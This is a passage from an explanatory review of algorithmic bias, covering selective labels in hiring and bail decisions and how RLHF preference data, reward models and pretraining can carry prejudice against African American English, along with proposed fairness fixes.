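About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The exploring model chose them much more often than the recruiters did, and the applicants it chose were almost three times as likely to be hired as those the recruiters chose. Its hiring rate was slightly below the exploiting model's, perhaps because exploration means interviewing some weaker candidates to learn about them. Even without information about race, ethnicity or gender, the exploring model chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

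The shares by race and gender are exact, but the models' hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants they chose. Recruiters gave about 210 of the 2,275 interview places in the later period to Black or Hispanic applicants. The exploring model would have given these applicants about 550 places, so at least 340 of its choices had no interview result. Li, Raymond and Bergman estimated the missing results from interviewed applicants with similar records, which works only if recruiters had no other useful information about the people they rejected.

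They checked this estimate in two ways. The simpler one used only applicants the company had interviewed. The researchers ranked these applicants by the exploring model's score and by a model of the recruiters' preferences, then took the top half of each ranking. Of the applicants who were only in the exploring model's top half, 17% were hired, compared with 6% of those who were only in the recruiter model's top half.

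The other check relied on the company assigning applicants to recruiters at random. Some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot good candidates in ways the data didn't capture, the people approved by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those with high scores from the exploring model were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

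These checks make it unlikely that the models' advantage comes only from missing data. But all the checks define success as being hired by the same company, and prejudiced interviewers and managers could have influenced who was hired. Li, Raymond and Bergman acknowledge this and interpret their results as improvements by the company's own standards. They also had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small number of employees. These outcomes were somewhat more closely related to the models' scores than to the recruiters' preferences, but managers' biases can affect ratings and promotions too.

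Biased outcomes may also help explain why the exploiting model chose so few Black and Hispanic applicants. The model learned from hiring results, not from recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Under Rambachan and Roth's theory, such a model might favour groups whom recruiters had held to a stricter standard, but only if the recruiters had useful information that the model lacked and the outcome was unbiased. There was no sign that recruiters had such information here. The results can't show whether the exploiting model learned the interviewers' prejudices, learned real differences between applicants, or simply had too few Black and Hispanic examples.

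Exploration would solve only the shortage of examples. If interviewers unfairly rejected Black candidates, the exploring model would select more of them for interviews at first, but as it recorded their rejections, it would predict with more certainty that they were poor choices. Li, Raymond and Bergman note that the gains in diversity from exploration would not last if minority applicants really were weaker. By the same logic, the gains would also disappear if interviewers consistently treated these applicants as weaker.

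*A Brave New World of Hiring*, a more recent field experiment, used applicants' later employment at other companies as the outcome. It found that an AI assessment predicted their employment success substantially better than human recruiters did. This check is more independent than one that relies on a single company's interviewers, although it would still miss a prejudice that employers share.

### Bail

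In bail cases, selective labels arise because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, reports that judges in its data were 3.6 percentage points more likely to set monetary bail for Black defendants than for white ones. This gap alone doesn't establish prejudice, because the defendants' risks might also differ. A better test compares Black and white defendants whom judges only just decided to release. If the Black defendants reoffend less often, judges are probably holding Black defendants to a stricter standard.

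Such a standard could lead to bias reversal here too. Suppose 300 Black and 300 white defendants have the same written record, and a third of each group has a 10% risk of reoffending, a third 30% and a third 50%. Judges release white defendants with a risk of up to 30%, but Black defendants only if their risk is 10%. Among those released, 20% of the white defendants and 10% of the Black defendants reoffend. A model trained on these outcomes would favour Black defendants, while one trained on the judges' decisions would recommend detaining Black defendants twice as often as white defendants.

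The reversal could disappear if the recorded outcome is a new arrest, because arrest records miss Fogliato and colleagues' hidden recidivists, who reoffend but aren't arrested. If police arrested all the Black defendants who reoffended but only half of the white ones, the recorded reoffending rate would be 10% for both groups, and the model would no longer favour Black defendants.

Courts often assign cases to judges at random, so researchers can compare strict and lenient judges the way Li, Raymond and Bergman compared recruiters. Lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would detain, which reveals outcomes that would otherwise be missing. Cowgill cites a 2017 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that evaluated an algorithm this way and found promising signs that it could reduce demographic bias.

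A fair prediction may not lead to a fair decision if a judge has the final say. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) observes that people frequently override algorithms' recommendations. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses a formal model to show that when the final decision-maker is biased, leaving group membership out of the prediction may not reduce disparities and can even increase them. For example, a judge who wrongly believes that Black defendants are riskier might adjust for race because the algorithm did not.

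## Language models trained on human preferences

Most of a chatbot's answers cannot be checked against a later outcome, so developers judge them by people's preferences. If those people share a prejudice, it can shape the chatbot.

### From choices to scores

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust it, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the usual procedure in four steps:

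1. Annotators rank different answers by a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness.
2. If several annotators ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote.
3. The developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score that fits the rankings.
4. The developer adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

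The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the chance that people prefer one answer to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of answer a. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. For each recorded choice, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer has a much higher score. With enough data, the difference in scores settles where the predicted chance of choosing each answer matches the share of annotators who chose it.

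In the fourth step, the developer rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the ideal result:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r/β)

β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β lets the scores dominate, while a large β keeps the model close to its original behaviour, including any biases from pretraining. Another common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

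### How a shared penalty enters the scores

Let q(a) be the score that answer a would earn from unprejudiced annotators, and let d(a) be 1 if the answer is in African American English and 0 if it isn't. If every annotator marks the dialect down by the same amount c, they choose a over b with probability

σ([q(a) − c·d(a)] − [q(b) − c·d(b)])

The reward model that best fits these choices is r(a) = q(a) − c·d(a), so the penalty becomes part of the score. Collecting more comparisons gives a more precise estimate of r but doesn't remove c. The same happens if d stands for a political or religious viewpoint. A developer also can't tell from the choices whether c is a prejudice or a real difference in quality, just as labels alone weren't enough to distinguish a biased annotator from an accurate one.

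Some prejudiced annotators are enough to skew the feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss a different bias, that annotators under prolonged strain may come to prefer comforting answers. They don't measure this effect, but their algebra applies to any shared bias. If a fraction f of judgements shifts by δ, the overall preference shifts by fδ.

For example, suppose two answers have the same content, but one is in African American English and the other is in mainstream English. Four-fifths of the annotators are unprejudiced and choose each answer half the time. The other fifth are prejudiced and choose the mainstream version 65% of the time. Overall, annotators choose the mainstream version 53% of the time, so its score is ln(0.53/0.47) ≈ 0.12 higher.

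The fourth step can turn this small lead into a large one, because it multiplies the odds of the mainstream version by e^(0.12/β). If the language model originally used the two versions equally often, it would use the mainstream one 53% of the time with a β of 1, 77% with a β of 0.1, and 98% with a β of 0.03.

Random labeling errors, unlike biased ones, would not favor either dialect. If annotators recorded the wrong choice 20% of the time regardless of dialect, an 80% preference would appear as 68%, and the scores would move closer together.

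### Open and hidden prejudice

Preference training can also remove one kind of prejudice and leave another in place. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models tweets in African American English and standard English translations of them. They measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race, so the researchers call the resulting associations covert stereotypes. They compare these with the overt stereotypes that models express when asked explicitly about African Americans.

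They tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded in Americans since 1933. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant used African American English and 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. Further tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain the results.

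Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which was trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The favourability scale runs from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability of overt stereotypes | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability of covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Strength of overt stereotypes | 0.14 | −0.12 |
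| Strength of covert stereotypes | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Of the four changes, only the two overt ones were statistically significant. But the comparison used only nine prompts per model, and the paper's figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.3 in covert favourability to a rise of about 0.55. Even the top of that range is well below the 0.83 gain in overt favourability, so the gap between the two probably widened. It is less certain that human feedback failed to reduce covert prejudice at all. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also have differed in ways other than human feedback.

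Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to pretraining text and point out that common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If no pair of answers differs in dialect, the annotators' choices provide no information about c in the formula. A model could then keep its prejudice from pretraining even if every annotator were fair.

*Aligning to What?* (2025) supports this account. It varied the base model, the preference dataset and the amount of training, and translated a preference dataset into African American English. Post-training had little effect on covert dialect bias.

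Later models still show bias against African American English. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three post-trained models (Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model) to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they gave the African American English versions worse ratings on nearly every trait, though most of the differences were small to moderate. The largest differences were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which partly describe a tweet's style. A model could mark down informal spelling on those traits without stereotyping the writer.

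The gaps between the models' ratings of the two versions generally grew when both versions appeared side by side, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. People, by contrast, might notice a double standard when they compare two similar cases.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often increased the gap, and they present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' results. But the two findings are compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group and asked for a description of it, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a tweet that the model could still read. A model might have learned to describe African Americans favorably and still rate their dialect lower.

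Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found smaller effects in ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models read statements by a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after a statement in African American English than after the same statement in standard English. All ten models showed this pattern for roommates, and nine showed it for neighbours. But the shifts were only modestly larger than those from changing trivial details, such as whether a person likes red or blue.

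Some of the effect may arise because the text is unfamiliar to the models. For roommates, African American English made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely, which a simple stereotype wouldn't do. Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between how hard a variety of English was for the models to predict and how negatively they described its speakers, though this is based on only four varieties.

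Together, these studies make it likely that covert dialect bias persisted in models released after 2024, though its measured size depends heavily on the test. The studies examined models that are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

### An audit of reward models

If annotators' choices penalise a dialect, a reward model trained on those choices should penalise it too. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used fixed rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American English, then checked how often each reward model still scored the preferred answer higher.

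All 17 models did worse on the translations, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt was a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal higher when the text was in mainstream English, but in the translation it gave the higher score to an answer that gave the PIN as "1234".

This is good evidence that reward models score the translated text less reliably, but not that they are biased against the dialect. Mire and colleagues tested for that bias by comparing the scores of the same text in both dialects. On the machine translations, all 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream English. On 2,365 pairs in which the dialect text came from real speakers, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference.

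The translations may explain the conflict. Linguistics students who speak the dialect rated one set of translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised odd spelling. The human-written texts have a different problem, because most were tweets with no prompt, while reward models normally score answers to prompts. Mire and colleagues suggest collecting dialect speakers' own answers to ordinary prompts, which would avoid both problems.

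All 17 models also scored replies in standard English higher when the prompt was in African American English. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn not to answer in the user's dialect. Whether that is a bias depends on what users want, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less if it used the dialect than if it used standard English.

### Annotators, pretraining or averaging

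Prejudiced annotators are one possible cause of such results. Another is the scarcity of African American English in training data. It is rare in the preference datasets that Mire and colleagues examined, and rarer in pretraining data. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), it makes up between 7 and 180 of every 100,000 documents in major datasets, partly because quality filters remove it more often than other text. A third possible cause is the way a developer combines the choices of people who want different things. An experiment can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

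| Suspected source | What the researcher changes | What stays the same | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The base model | Preference data and training settings | The bias differs between base models |
| Annotators | Who chooses between the answers | Answers, instructions and base model | The bias differs between sets of annotators |
| Averaging | How the developer combines the choices | The choices and the base model | Badly served groups do better when kept separate |

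*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models trained with identical data and settings kept different values depending on their base model, with Llama and Gemma among those tested. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) likewise found that when instruction data was swapped between base models, patterns of bias followed the pretraining. It studied errors of reasoning (cognitive biases), not prejudice against groups.

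*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured Olmo-3-7B's overall bias at 35.8% after training on example answers, 46.2% after preference training, and 51.5% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These figures don't isolate dialect bias, but they show that later training can add to the bias left by pretraining. They can't show whether the added bias came from the people who supplied the preferences or from training that exaggerated an existing tendency.

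None of these studies uses the second design, so none measures how much of the bias comes from the annotators. Sap and colleagues had people with different beliefs rate the same posts. A similar study could have two groups with different beliefs choose between the same answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

Averaging can harm a group even when nobody is prejudiced. Suppose 70% of annotators choose a short answer over a long one 90% of the time, and the other 30% choose the short one 10% of the time. The short answer wins 66% of comparisons and scores 0.66 higher than the long one. With a β of 0.1, a language model that originally gave both answers equally often would give the short one more than 99% of the time after training. Hiring more annotators in the same proportions would not change this result.

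### When disagreement is an error

The 30% in this example have made no mistake if the aim is to satisfy users, but most of their choices are wrong if the developer hired annotators to pick short answers. Coyne distinguishes three views of the annotator's job that explain the difference.

On the first view, called extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Any departure from what the designers would have chosen therefore counts as an error. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with the researchers' rankings.

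On the second view, evidence, annotators supply information about something that doesn't depend on the designers. It may be a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. On the third view, authority, annotators help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Coyne argues that these annotators must be a random or representative group, and that the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions.

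Suppose an annotator prefers an answer that portrays speakers of African American English as uneducated. The target label, and therefore the error, depends on the view:

- Under extension, the choice is an error if the designers would reject the answer. If they share the prejudice, the choice is correct.
- If it is evidence about a fact, the choice is an error even if everyone agrees with it.
- If it is evidence about a community's opinions, the choice may accurately record a prejudice that is common there.
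- Under authority, the choice is a vote, and the developer can't discard it just because the designers disagree. Coyne adds that annotators' discretion need not be unlimited, and that their reading of a word like "harmful" must still be a reasonable one.

The same reasoning can protect an annotator who knows more than the designers do. If the designers find a dialect phrase offensive, an annotator who recognises it as harmless would score poorly on a test of agreement with them, even though that annotator's judgement may be the best available evidence of whether the phrase is harmful.

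A developer must therefore choose a view of the annotators' role before choosing a quality check. Comparing annotators' answers with the designers' own suits the extension view. Agreement between annotators can be a useful sign of quality when there is a fact to find, but it makes little sense as a test of votes. Coyne warns against contradictory procedures, such as recruiting people to represent a community and then removing those who disagree with the designers. Coyne advises dividing the task and using the view that fits each part. For instance, a developer might treat judgements of accuracy as evidence and preferences about tone as votes.

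### Fairness constraints on the reward model

Some researchers try to correct the scores during training. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. The penalty grows for as long as the reward model's average probability of ranking the preferred answer first differs between groups by more than a set tolerance. One version requires demographic parity, another equalized odds, and a third parity within each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

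They trained reward models on PRISM, a dataset of preferences that records demographic details, and used the models to choose answers on BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't give enough information to tell, for example, which of two people did something, so the correct answer is that there is no way to know. The table shows bias scores on these questions, where 0 means no leaning towards or against stereotypes.

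| | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Parity within levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 | 6.81 | 12.96 | 10.55 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 | 10.86 | 9.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 | 10.87 | 8.04 |

Every version reduced the bias. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose for Phi and changed little for Gemma and Qwen. The test is fairly independent because the benchmark's right answers don't come from the annotators whose choices trained the reward model. But the comparison is with the original language models. Without results for a reward model trained on PRISM with no constraint, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the constraints rather than the new data.

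The constraints also depend on the recorded preferences. Suppose annotators choose the stereotyped answer 70% of the time, both on questions about women and on questions about men. A reward model that predicts these choices equally well for both groups satisfies the constraint by reproducing the bias, as the earlier copying model did.

Choi and colleagues prove that, for the same β, a language model trained with the constrained scores is at least as fair as one trained with ordinary scores, apart from a small error that shrinks with more training and larger groups. The theorem defines fairness the same way the constraint does. The guarantee also only compares the two models, and a large β would keep both close to the biases of the original one.

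### A separate reward model for each group

Constraints still produce one set of scores for everyone. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) instead sort preferences into clusters and train a separate reward model on each. They simulated 60 annotators in three groups that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. The annotators made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The table shows how often the reward models predicted each group's choices.

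| | One reward model | Separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Group called the majority | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First minority group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second minority group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

All three groups gained, and the group that had been served best was now served worst. The result supports the idea that averaging can do harm even when nobody is prejudiced, but the baseline was unusually weak. Its overall accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, so almost any sensible change might have helped. Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the gap to a majority outweighing minorities, but that explanation is uncertain because each group had 20 annotators.

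They did not train a language model on the scores, and their groups differed only in style. If most raters were prejudiced, separate reward models would stop them from outvoting everyone else, but one model would learn their prejudice undiluted by other people's preferences. This approach may be acceptable if the developer regards preferences as votes about style, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an answer is defamatory or false.

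### Fairness labels from another model

A developer who doesn't trust the annotators could use a language model to identify bias instead. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) generated 255,000 reasoning steps about BBQ questions and used GPT-4o-mini to label each step as biased or unbiased. They then trained a small reward model on these labels. To make a decision, a language model generates 32 chains of reasoning, and the reward model gives each chain an average fairness score s. The decision is a vote among the chains' answers, with each chain weighted in proportion to e^(s/τ).

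In one case about a defendant's risk of reoffending, a chain that treated race as neutral scored 0.93, and a chain that cited race as a risk factor scored 0.70. With τ at 0.2, the first chain's vote counts about 3.2 times as much as the second's. A smaller τ would increase that ratio.

On the COMPAS criminal records, this method reduced the gap in false positives between Black and white defendants by 25% to 75% and kept accuracy about the same. It also narrowed gaps in moderating online comments and in predicting people's occupations from biographies. These results show that the labels were useful beyond the questions that produced them. However, the measures rely on recorded reoffending for COMPAS and on annotators' judgements of toxicity for online comments, and both may be biased.

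Hall and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against their own judgements of 100 steps. The model agreed with people 75% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88% of the time. However, the model labelled 79% of all steps unbiased. If people labelled about the same share unbiased, a program that called every step unbiased would have matched them at least as well as the model did.

The model also sometimes wrongly flagged a harmless step just because it named a group. It missed implicit bias that could be recognised only from context, and it accepted invented details based on stereotypes. A reward model trained on labels with these errors could learn to penalise open mentions of race while overlooking proxies for it. GPT-3.5 showed a similar gap, with more favourable overt stereotypes than GPT-3 but similar covert ones.

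A likely reason, based on Coyne's account of AI feedback, is that a model applying a principle written by designers gets its understanding of words like "harmful" from its pretraining text. Replacing annotators with a model therefore removes their prejudices from this step but brings in those of the pretraining text. Hofmann and colleagues trace covert prejudice against African American English to that same source.
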